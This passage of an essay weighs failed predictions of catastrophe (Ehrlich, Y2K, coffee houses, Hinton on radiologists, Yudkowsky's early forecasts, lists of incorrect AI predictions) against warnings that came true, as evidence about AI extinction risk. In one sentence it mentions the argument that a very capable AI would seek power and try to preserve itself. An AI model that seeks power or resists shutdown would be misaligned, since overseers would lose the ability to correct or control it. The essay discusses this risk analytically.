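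Survival is still some evidence that the danger was small, because a planet is more likely to survive a small danger than a large one. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen and is still alive after they fire. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still have good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers disagree about whether a whole species can reason about its survival in the same way.

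Smaller disasters offer a way around the problem because they leave plenty of survivors to record them. If nuclear war had been very likely in every decade since 1945, there would probably have been at least one limited nuclear war by now. There has been none, which supports Mueller's view that the danger was lower than people feared. Nobody can yet judge the danger of superintelligence this way, because nobody has built one.

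Mueller's joke that people who gave AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity will later claim to have been "90 percent right" applies here too, since humanity would have to survive for a very long time before they were proved wrong. If the chance of extinction were 10% in every decade, humanity would still have a 59% chance of surviving five decades (0.9⁵), and its chance of survival would stay above 10% for 21 decades. Surviving that long would not prove the sceptics right either. Both sides would be easier to judge if they predicted smaller events that could be checked sooner.

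### Warnings that changed the outcome

Some predictions of disaster turn out wrong because people act on them. Anyone can say this about any false alarm, so the claim needs evidence that the danger was real and that the response was large enough to have averted it.

The ozone layer meets this test. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. High in the atmosphere, sunlight breaks CFCs apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, then gives up that oxygen atom and can destroy another ozone molecule, repeating this many thousands of times. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to cut CFCs. They eventually ended almost all production, and the amount of chlorine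 in the upper atmosphere has since fallen. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists simulated a world without these controls and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065.

Landau-Taylor lists the replacement of CFCs among the problems that "the normal operation of industry" solved. Industry did develop the substitutes, but governments made companies switch because of the warning about ozone depletion and the discovery of the ozone hole.

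The year 2000 computer bug is a harder case. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in 2000 a computer could subtract 65 from 00 and calculate the age of somebody born in 1965 as minus 65. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs. Some faults remained, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women, who then received wrong screening results for Down's syndrome. But the widespread breakdown that some people had feared did not happen.

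The Y2K repairs certainly prevented many failures, but it is less clear that they prevented a disaster, because countries that had done much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had little trouble. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from fixes that others had paid for. The bug was probably real and the worst forecasts exaggerated it, though we can't know what would have happened without the repairs.

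Ehrlich's warning cannot have prompted India to start importing seed for the new wheat, because the imports began before his book appeared. But earlier fears of hunger had helped attract funding for the plant breeding, so other people who shared his worry deserve some of the credit for the wheat.

Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* blames Ehrlich's book for a wave of repression around the world. Ehrlich had called for population control in the United States "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and Demsas attacks him for supporting coercive sterilization in India. The Indian government sterilized some eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure. Ehrlich helped to make compulsion seem reasonable, though he did not start India's birth-control programme, which by his own account dated from 1951. People who argue that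 even a small chance of an AI catastrophe justifies drastic measures should count the harm those measures would do if the warning proved false.

### Mass death short of extinction

According to CSIS, AI is only the newest of many panics, every one of them mistaken, but its list leaves out the warnings that came true. In 1887 Friedrich Engels predicted a world war lasting three or four years, in which eight to ten million soldiers would kill one another, famine and disease would spread, and dozens of monarchies would fall. The First World War lasted a little over four years, killed about nine million soldiers and brought down the rulers of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia. Engels is a selected example too, and he wrongly expected the war to make the victory of the working class inevitable. But one such case is enough to refute the claim that these warnings always fail.

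Ehrlich also warned of a pandemic in *The Population Bomb*, and that warning now looks better than his predictions of famine. He wrote that a "super flu", natural or escaped from a weapons programme, might spread quickly around the world by modern transport, and that 500 million deaths were "not inconceivable". Covid-19 spread that way half a century later, though it killed far fewer people, and vaccines arrived sooner than he had thought possible. His cautious warning about a pandemic was more useful than his predictions of famine, which he had presented as certain.

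AI could also do enormous harm without killing everyone. Someone who dismissed Baldwin's 1932 warning because earlier alarms had proved false would have been right that civilization would survive, but badly prepared for the war.

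## Coffee and other inventions that were feared

Some people who doubt AI risk use a milder example than famine or war. They argue that fear of AI is baseless because the fear of coffee was. The best-known version is a thread on X that Yann LeCun and others shared. Daniel Jeffries, a technology writer, appears to have written it. The blogger algon33 names him in *the doomers were right* (2025) as someone who has made this argument. The thread blamed resistance to coffee on alcohol sellers and on monarchs, saying that "Kings and queens saw coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution".

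### Why kings disliked coffee houses

The monarchs who feared coffee houses had some reason to. On 29 December 1675 Charles II ordered every coffee house in England to close from 10 January. He complained that tradesmen wasted their time there, but his main charge was that customers invented and spread "False, Malitious and Scandalous Reports" about his government. Rebels had beheaded his father in 1649, before England had any coffee houses, so he had grounds to worry about sedition wherever it came from. After an outcry, he withdrew the order two days before it was due to take effect and let the owners stay open if they promised to keep out seditious papers.

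Thirteen years later his brother James II lost the throne in the Glorious Revolution. On 12 July 1789, two days before the fall of the Bastille, the journalist Camille Desmoulins called a crowd to arms outside the Café de Foy in Paris. Scott Alexander, whose 2024 essay is the fullest reply to the coffee argument, says in a footnote that organising in coffee houses contributed to both revolutions.

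The evidence supports saying that coffee houses contributed to the revolutions of 1688 and 1789, but not much more. William of Orange removed James II with an army, and France in 1789 was bankrupt and short of bread. The historian Steven Pincus argues that coffee houses all over England became important places for political argument. The historian Brian Cowan is more cautious, and stresses that the state licensed and watched them and that the crown's supporters used them too. Still, Charles II had some reason to fear them. Most people today are glad that kings lost power, so they don't count the coffee houses' part in it as a harm.

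Charles II was worried about the conversation in coffeehouses, not the drink. Fears about the drink itself have a worse record. In 1981, researchers at Harvard reported a link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, which later studies mostly failed to confirm. That cancer scare is a better example of a groundless fear of coffee than Charles's worry.

### Alexander's halibut

Alexander mainly objects to the logic. He says he constantly meets people who cite a worry that came to nothing and conclude that the worry about AI will too. In his parody of this argument, somebody once wrongly thought that halibut were not a kind of fish, so AI is also a kind of fish.

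The parody is slightly unfair. A mistake about halibut has no connection with AI, whereas coffee and AI were both new things that alarmed people, so a listener can at least guess which group of cases the speaker has in mind. Alexander tries two guesses. The speaker may mean that most technologies turn out fine, but people make the same argument with overpopulation, which is not a technology. Or the speaker may mean that the world never ends, but the warnings about overpopulation were of mass death, not extinction. Alexander replies that plenty of prophecies of mass death have come true, and names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. Many people had predicted the war, but not the other two.

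He then admits that his own side argues the same way. He had liked Stuart Russell's story about Rutherford and the chain reaction, but an unkind summary of it is that one thing was possible, so superintelligence is possible too. He looks for a reading that makes sense of both stories.

These cases might be existence proofs. One example is enough to refute anyone who claims absolute certainty, but few people claim that. A single case also doesn't oblige anyone to be much humbler, just as someone who is sure he won't win the lottery has no reason to change his mind when he hears that somebody once did.

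Examples like coffee might instead serve as reminders of many other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games, much as Rutherford is a reminder of the experts who dismissed flying machines. But people can just as easily remember tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, which too few people worried about until they had done great damage. The reminder supports the argument only if false panics are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander thinks that proving this is somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle", and that insisting on proof would rule out most ordinary argument. Appeals to bias have the same problem, because a bias towards worrying can always be matched with a plausible bias towards ignoring what is frightening or expensive to fix.

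Alexander's last attempt to understand the argument treats the coffee example as one piece of evidence among many. Suppose someone argues that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. If the speaker picked tanks at random from a hundred aspects of the war, the listener learns a little. If the speaker went looking for Russian strengths, the listener learns almost nothing, since two evenly matched armies will each be better at something. The coffee example was presumably picked because it fits, and Alexander doubts that even a fairly chosen case would count for much compared with direct evidence about AI. He ends by saying he still doesn't know what people who use the argument are thinking.

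People who cite the fear of coffee are probably arguing from frequency, like most people who list failed predictions. They think people generally tend to fear new things too much, and they use coffee only as an example. Unlike the example alone, this general claim is one that researchers can test.

### Fear of what is new

Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, surveyed 1,500 American adults in December 2019. They asked which of 24 inventions and social changes were contributing to the decline of today's youth, and which ones each person had grown up with. About 73% blamed social media and 54% blamed smartphones, but only 5% blamed radio, 2% novels and 1.5% jazz, all of which had alarmed earlier generations. People were 56% more likely to call an item corrupting if they had not grown up with it.

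The comparison is within each person, so it does not merely reflect older people's gloomier view of the young. But the effect is modest, and the coefficient fell from 0.09 to 0.04 once the analysis allowed for some items being more worrying than others. The question also told people that children appear to be in decline, which encouraged them to look for something to blame.

Familiarity evidently affects how people judge a technology, but the survey cannot show which group judges it correctly. People who did not grow up with smartphones may exaggerate the harm, or people who did may have stopped noticing it. Protzko and Schooler say they make no claim about whether any of the items is harmful. People have grown used to cars, which kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and only 4% of the survey's respondents thought that driving them was corrupting the young.

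*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes how these fears recur. The number of radios in America grew from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared them to alcoholics. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring in laws restricting them. Teenage aggression continued, and people later blamed it on television and then on video games.

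In Orben's account, the public begins to worry about a new technology. Politicians gain credit by taking up the worry but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether radio or smartphones harm children in general. Before they can give useful answers, the public begins to worry about another new technology.

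Orben describes the pattern well but does not count cases. She chose well-known panics and did not compare them with inventions that frightened nobody or with fears that proved justified. She also finds that research did not settle these worries. For example, people lost interest in whether radio damaged children because television had arrived.

Orben does not think the pattern is a reason to relax, either. She writes that seriously harmful technologies are just a matter of time, if they do not exist already. She also takes up an argument by David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology. He argued that by the time a technology's bad effects are obvious, society depends on it too much to change it easily. In 2025 she and Nathan Matias of Cornell University argued in *Science* that research on digital harms moves too slowly for governments to hold companies to account. The University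 of Cambridge cited AI as one example when it announced their paper.

*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* applies the pattern to AI more directly. It notes that portable cameras, drones and wearable devices each set off a panic about privacy before people accepted them, and suggests that at least some concerns about AI may fade in the same way. The claim is careful and may well be right about some of them. But people can get used to cameras that remain just as intrusive, and they could not get used to extinction because no one would be left.

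The resemblance is also weaker than it looks. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains fear of each new medium as a "moral panic", the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for intense public fear, often amplified by the media, about a threat to society's values. In a typical moral panic, respectable outsiders worry about what something will do to other people, usually the young. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) points out that the main people warning of catastrophe from AI are the chief executives, senior scientists and investors of the companies building it. It adds that they are also demanding money, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules, which recalls Jones's complaint about "criti-hype". People who warn of extinction also expect to die along with everyone else, whereas Preston did not expect radio dramas to harm her.

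### A count of false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms about health and the environment in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European report. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction, mostly from a few books by critics of regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the supposed danger and scientists could later say with high confidence that the danger was not real.

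Four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms. In one, the American government set out in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died as a result. The other three were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, a maize disease that officials expected to return in force, and resistance to irradiating food. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real dangers, including acid rain, which had damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the science was unsettled.

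The strict definition explains much of this result. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it does not count as a false alarm because no government withdrew the vaccine. The claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer is excluded for the same reason. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study used questionable criteria and labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

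They go too far when they conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. Their 88 cases came from critics' lists, and the missed warnings came from a report whose editors had looked for them, so neither collection shows how common either mistake is. The study does show that many cases on a list of famous overreactions may turn out not to be overreactions when someone checks them.

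### Tobacco and leaded petrol

Charles II's grandfather, James I, also disliked a fashionable import. In *A Counterblaste to Tobacco* (1604), he called smoking "dangerous to the Lungs" and mentioned an oily soot found inside heavy smokers after their deaths. Much of his medicine was nonsense, and he was also motivated by snobbery and contempt for the Native Americans from whom Europeans had learned to smoke, but he was right that smoking harms the lungs. Researchers established the link with lung cancer around 1950, cigarette companies spent decades casting doubt on it, and tobacco now kills about seven million people a year.

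Coffee and tobacco are a problem for anyone who reasons from a general tendency for fears of new things to pass. Both were new stimulants from abroad that became popular in seventeenth-century England, and kings denounced both. An observer in 1680 who held that such fears always pass would have been right about coffee and disastrously wrong about tobacco. The observer would have had to study what smoke does to the lungs to tell the two cases apart.

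Leaded petrol was a different kind of missed warning, because experts described the danger early and clearly. In the early 1920s General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made the compound died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the American government called a conference the following year. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the harm would build up so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before the public noticed. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and industry paid for most of the research for decades. Lead from exhausts damaged the brains of children around the world, and the last country to sell the fuel for cars, Algeria, stopped only in 2021. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has a chapter on the case.

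Like Engels's forecast of a world war, these two cases are selected examples, so they don't show how often alarm is justified. They also differ from AI in that the companies that sold cigarettes and leaded petrol insisted their products were safe, while several leading AI developers say theirs could be catastrophic.

### Were the doomers right?

In the October 2025 essay, algon33 goes through a list of fears that people like to mock and makes the bolder claim that the worriers were correct. In algon33's account, television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read difficult works, books weakened memorisation, coffee houses helped to overturn the social order, and machines put textile workers out of work. The essay makes similar claims about changes in sexual morality and marriage.

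The textile workers' fear was the most accurate. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom weavers around 1820 and perhaps 40,000 by 1850, and the wages of those who remained had collapsed. The fear about memory was partly right. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would make learners forgetful, and few people now can recite an epic poem. It is much less clear that their memories are worse in general, and most readers would think writing was worth the loss. The fear of coffee houses falls between these two, since coffee houses helped revolutionaries but did not cause the revolutions.

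The claim about reading is too strong. Americans read less for pleasure than they used to, but that does not mean they are unable to read, and other things changed besides television and the internet.

On sexuality and marriage, the essay says only that the warnings came true from the point of view of the people who gave them. Attitudes did change in ways those people would have hated, but legal reforms often followed changes in opinion already under way, so the reforms were not clearly the cause. Some specific predictions also failed, such as the claim by opponents of gay marriage that it would lead to the legalisation of bestiality.

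Most of these fears were about losing a way of life, and many people welcomed the loss when it came. Nobody feared that everyone would die, so the cases the essay gets right are weak evidence about extinction. They are more relevant to everyday worries about AI, especially about jobs. Industry eventually created far more work than the power loom destroyed, and economists rightly cite this against predictions of permanent mass unemployment. But most of the handloom weavers were right about their own trade, and many were too old to learn another.

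## Recent predictions about AI, and the lists that collect the failures

The handloom weavers were right to fear for their trade. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, warned that AI threatened radiologists' trade, but it has grown since. Hinton now warns that AI could cause human extinction, and people who doubt him often bring up his radiology prediction. Citing it is fairer than citing Lord Kelvin's failed predictions, because it came from the same man and concerned much the same technology.

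### Hinton and the radiologists

At a machine learning conference in Toronto, Hinton compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would outperform them. Most retellings stop there, but the podcast Data Skeptic includes his next words, "it might be ten years". A slightly paraphrased version in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* adds that "we got plenty of radiologists already". Hinton repeated the ten-year hedge to the *New Yorker*, in a passage posted on the radiology forum AuntMinnie.

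Hinton's five-year period ended in 2021 and his ten-year period in November 2026. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates two claims that people usually judge together. The first, that AI would become better than radiologists at diagnosing from images, was within Hinton's expertise. The second, that hospitals should stop training radiologists, also depended on law, insurance and what radiologists do all day.

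On standard test sets, the claim about ability came true early. In 2017 a model called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that several companies had models that beat radiologists on such tests for hundreds of diseases. She also explained that these results overstate how well the models work in practice. Most models look for one finding in one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover even part of a day's work. Developers usually leave blurred images and ambiguous diagnoses out of the training data, so the models do best on the easiest cases. When researchers test a model on scans from other hospitals, its performance can fall by up to 20 percentage points. One radiologist told her about a model that mistook surgical staples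 for bleeding.

General-purpose models also did badly in 2025 on *Radiology's Last Exam*, a set of 50 difficult cases from Datta and colleagues. Radiologists got 83% of them right and the best model, GPT-5, got 30%. About two months later Google's Gemini 3 scored 51%, ahead of the trainee radiologists. Specialised software did better in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. The software sorted mammograms by risk so that most went to one radiologist instead of the usual two. This method found 29% more cancers and cut readings by 44%. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial did not test the software alone.

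By Hinton's first deadline, AI was better than radiologists at some narrow reading tasks but not at reading the whole range of ordinary scans. It is harder to say whether AI met the second deadline, because general-purpose models have improved a great deal since those tests.

The claim about jobs was wrong by either deadline. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, 2026). American hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026 and filled 97.6% of them (Synthesis Health, *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?*, 2026). Training takes five or six years, so a doctor who started in 2016 despite Hinton's prediction would have qualified around Hinton's first deadline, when jobs were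 plentiful.

Mousa gives several reasons. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, though the share is probably higher for those who now work remotely. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Faster reading also creates more work. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists read scans faster, and imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

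Some of the shortage has nothing to do with AI. Marit Health points out that in 1997 Congress froze the number of training places Medicare funds and did not raise the cap meaningfully until 2021. The share of medical students applying to radiology had already reached a 25-year low in 2015, before Hinton spoke. The number of radiologists is therefore a poor measure of how well AI reads scans, though it is a fair test of Hinton's advice.

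Hinton has since told the *New York Times* that he was right about the direction but wrong about the speed, and that he had been thinking too narrowly about image analysis, The Decoder reported. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put his error at about a factor of three, which would extend his prediction from five years to fifteen, or to 2031.

Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Because they still have their jobs, he is more confident that AI will not displace people in other jobs. But AI could still displace workers later, and radiologists have legal protections that most workers lack. Mousa mentions content moderation, where machines already make 94% of the decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

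Hinton overestimated how fast the software would improve, which is a reason to distrust any date he gives for superintelligence, especially one he calls obvious. He also wrongly assumed that hospitals would need fewer people once software could read scans. His warnings about extinction do not depend on that assumption, because they rest on the argument that a very capable AI would seek power and try to preserve itself.

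### Early forecasts by people who warn about AI

In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge forecast that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists this as false since 2023. But Vinge knew of the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been saying such things for thirty years, so he added more specifically that he would be surprised if the event came "before 2005 or after 2030". Since 2030 has not yet passed, a fair entry would give both deadlines.

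In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, asked what would happen if computing speed doubled every two years and AIs took over the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar year, the next six months, then three months. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), at which point the speed becomes infinite. Like Heinz von Foerster's population curve, this reaches infinity in a finite time, a sign that one of the assumptions must fail first. Researchers who think faster still have to wait for factories to make the next chips. The Archive gives the forecast a deadline of 2021, but the passage it quotes contains no date, and the count begins only when AI reaches human level.

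In 2001, Yudkowsky guessed that his own group's "seed AI", a program meant to improve itself, would go critical "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", but nothing of the kind happened.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, used this record in a 2022 essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, to argue that some people gave too much weight to Yudkowsky's opinion that AI would very probably kill everyone. Besides the 2001 forecast, he cited Yudkowsky's view in 1999 that advanced nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, would probably arrive by 2010 and wipe out humanity by default. He also cited a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky thought that a small team might suddenly produce an AI that overtook the rest of the world. The leading systems have instead come from large companies that spend billions on computing.

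Some people replied that it was unfair to judge Yudkowsky by what he wrote at about 20 and had long since disowned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led work on the "AI 2027" scenario, thought nobody who had written about the subject for as long had a better record. He compared Yudkowsky to Leo Szilard, who was wrong about many things but foresaw the atomic bomb years before other people. Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level in days, was closer to his position in their 2008 debate than to Hanson's.

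The point about age is reasonable, but if Yudkowsky's admirers discount his early mistakes, they should not give him much credit for his early insights either. At first he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and he came to expect catastrophe only later. His forecasts from 1996 and 2001 were failed promises, like Herbert Simon's, and they are mainly a reason to doubt his dates. The nanotechnology forecast is more damaging because it was a false alarm about extinction.

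Garfinkel and Kokotajlo each chose examples that supported their own case, so neither gives Yudkowsky's overall rate of success. But Garfinkel's modest conclusion doesn't depend on that rate. A few confident mistakes are enough to make someone's word less reliable, though readers can still check Yudkowsky's arguments for themselves.

### Doubters who were wrong

People who expect little from AI seldom write down a date, so their mistakes are harder to find. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (May 2026), Dylan Matthews describes one of his own. In 2015, as a journalist, he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and was surprised that most conversations were about AI risk. He then wrote a *Vox* article about his fear that speculation about "a technology that didn't exist" was distracting a movement that could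 help the world's poorest people. He now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

Matthews had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock. They weren't, and he now thinks this was because they were worse at prediction than he had believed, or less interested in it. In Yudkowsky's terms, he was waiting for a fire alarm. He was also biased against anything that resembled futurism. He now trusts the people who took AI seriously early on much more. One example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote, it was on track for $650 billion to $700 billion.

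Matthews is persuasive about his own mistake, but the people he met in 2015 have been proved right only about AI's importance. They disagreed about its dangers then and still do. He also chose his forecasters after seeing who had done well, and he admits that an earlier group of futurists, the Extropians, did badly. He now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, so he has a stake in the subject. The foundation used to employ Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster he praises.

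Other doubters made testable claims. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text explains that an object resting on a table will move when somebody pushes the table. He concluded that a model trained only on text would never learn this, even if it were a "GPT-5000". He was wrong about this example, because within about a year such models were answering questions of this kind correctly. He may still be right that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world.

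In January 2023, after ChatGPT had earned a D on one of his midterm exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of them by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on its first attempt that March. One exam could not settle the bet, but Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that "GPT-4 is the wolf itself." He had won every one of his public bets that had come due, but those were mostly on politics and economics, and his record there evidently did not help him predict AI.

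Gary Marcus's predictions are harder to score. GISAXS's *Talk:AI predictions* lists his articles under "Skeptical", including "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" from March 2022 and one from April 2024 on evidence that language models were reaching diminishing returns. Neither title includes a deadline or the amount of progress that would refute it. Still, if deep learning had been at a wall in 2022, it would not have produced a proof of VP ≠ VNP in 2026. In Marcus's defence, the 2022 article recommended combining neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and the people who released that proof used one such system, Lean, to check it.

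### Lists that admit only failures

Patrick Grady started the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, according to The Living Library's page of the same name. The archive has 37 entries, the earliest from 1958. Its preface gives its purpose as "neither ridicule nor vindication", although its web address plays on the boy who cried wolf.

Each entry is labelled either "closed (falsified)" or "open", with no label for a forecast that came true. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. If it does, his entry will fit neither label. Every closed entry is therefore a failed forecast, and this would be true however good AI forecasters were.

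The entries in these lists need checking. In the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, the *Marvin Minsky* entry quotes the prediction that machines would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, but doesn't mention that Minsky denied making it. The *Geoffrey Hinton* entry omits his words "it might be ten years" and cites the growing number of radiologists to refute a prediction about how well deep learning would perform.

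The entry for the investor Vinod Khosla confuses tasks with jobs in the same way. In 2012 he said that technology would replace 80% of "what doctors do" within a decade. The Archive's rebuttal is that the number of doctors had not fallen by 80%. Khosla was almost certainly wrong about the tasks too, but showing that requires different evidence. Another entry quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes under a second of thought, "either now or in the near future". The Archive gives this prediction a deadline of 2021, which does not appear in the quotation.

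Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a machine-made list, gives one missed deadline for each of 23 forecasters and reports that all but one "aimed too soon". This is weaker evidence of over-optimism than it sounds, because it follows mostly from how the list was compiled. Someone who says that a machine will exist by 2020 can miss the deadline only by expecting it too soon. A forecaster can err the other way only by saying that something will *not* happen by a certain date, as Caplan did, and few people do that. A second version of the list has 29 forecasters and a new headline about how recent misses cluster around cars, jobs, agents and AGI. Both versions include a warning that the list is a curated sample and not a census.

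In September 2026, Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank also used the errors of great minds as evidence. One of his examples was Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, the standard for wired computer networks. In 1995 Metcalfe predicted that the internet would collapse catastrophically in 1996, and in 1997 he blended and ate the column in front of an audience. Metcalfe is a better example for sceptics than Ken Olsen or Clifford Stoll because he did predict a disaster. He expected traffic to overwhelm the network, but companies added capacity faster than he expected, much as food production outran Ehrlich's forecasts. But such errors are equally a reason to doubt the great minds who say that AI is safe.

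Deutsche Bank's own researchers still study superintelligence despite such errors. *生存还是毁灭？* (张, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes a 20-page report from the bank's research institute. The report starts from the view, common in Silicon Valley, that superintelligence will arrive around 2030, and works out what would follow for investors. It lists five early signs, including a fall in junior hiring and a widening gap in revenue per employee between the best and worst companies.

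Another sign is the share of real freelance projects that AI agents can complete to a professional standard on a test called the Remote Labor Index. The bank put the best score at about 20%. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for a new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Signs like these are more useful than a list of old mistakes because people can check them before 2030.

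### Ledgers that also record successes

AI Prophecy Index (2025) scores predictions as right or wrong and calculates a hit rate from those that have come due. This avoids the Archive's main fault, but the choice of forecasters creates another. All 56 predictions come from Aschenbrenner, Cotra and the researcher Carl Shulman, who are known for taking rapid AI progress seriously, so their hit rate cannot show how well AI forecasters do in general. It can't even show how well people with their views do, since the site may have chosen these three because their forecasts had become famous.

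The scoring, done partly by AI, is sometimes generous. Aschenbrenner predicted that large technology companies would earn more than $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. The Index marks this as confirmed by adding up the entire revenue of three cloud businesses, including $128.7 billion for Amazon's, although much of that money pays for ordinary storage and computing. The prediction may well be true, but those figures don't show it. Another entry credits Cotra with predicting that no major AI company has stated how much of its computing power it will devote to alignment at a critical moment. That is an observation about the present, presumably correct when she made it.

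The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, uses a better method. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them all. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if the partly right predictions count as half. Nobody could drop the embarrassing predictions afterwards, so the total is a fair record of one group's forecasts.

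However, the same people chose the questions and marked the answers, and they could raise their score by making safer predictions. A hit rate of 48% might be impressive for unlikely forecasts but poor for nearly certain ones. When the programmer Dan Luu examined the records of well-known futurists, he took the names from Wikipedia's list instead of choosing them himself.

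## What a selected example can and cannot support

Luu avoided choosing his own examples, but most people who argue from failed predictions do choose them. A selected example is one that somebody cites because it fits their point, rather than because it met a rule set beforehand. It can refute a claim that something always happens, or show that a way of reasoning can lead to a wrong conclusion, but it can't show how often predictions fail.

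### Breaking a rule with one case

In a video for the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that there was "no rational basis for concern" about AI becoming more intelligent than people. Doom scenarios assume that machines will soon build machines that surpass us. But she said nobody can specify exactly what operations those machines would have to carry out, because anyone who knew would already have built them.

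Olle Häggström, a researcher at the same institute, objects in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (November 2026) that her argument "proves too much". Its only premise about superhuman AI is that nobody has built any, so it applies equally to every technology that doesn't exist yet. When Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in August 1939, nobody could have given instructions for building a bomb, so by Hattiangadi's rule their letter had no rational basis. Economists would also have to stop forecasting growth, since they expect most of it to come from new and better technology.

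Häggström obviously chose the letter because it suited him, but Hattiangadi's rule allows no exceptions, so if the letter was reasonable, the rule is wrong. She could repair it by requiring a concern to have a mechanism that scientists have measured, which fission had by August 1939 and self-improving AI still lacks. People following the repaired rule would still have ignored Szilard in 1934, but it is a more serious argument because it depends on evidence about AI.

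Breaking the rule does not make superintelligence any more likely. Häggström doesn't claim this, and on the question of likelihood he refers readers to technical studies of whether AI could speed up its own development. He also has some sympathy for the thought behind Hattiangadi's argument. He likes to quote the writer Nassim Taleb's remark that a Stone Age forecaster who could foresee the wheel would already know how to build one. But he reads Taleb as recommending humility about forecasts, whereas Hattiangadi uses the difficulty of forecasting to dismiss them.

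A single counterexample does not refute a claim about what *usually* happens. Someone who says that warnings of mass death usually fail can accept that Friedrich Engels was right about the First World War. To test the claim, someone has to count how many such warnings came true and how many failed.

### Why a chosen failure gives no rate

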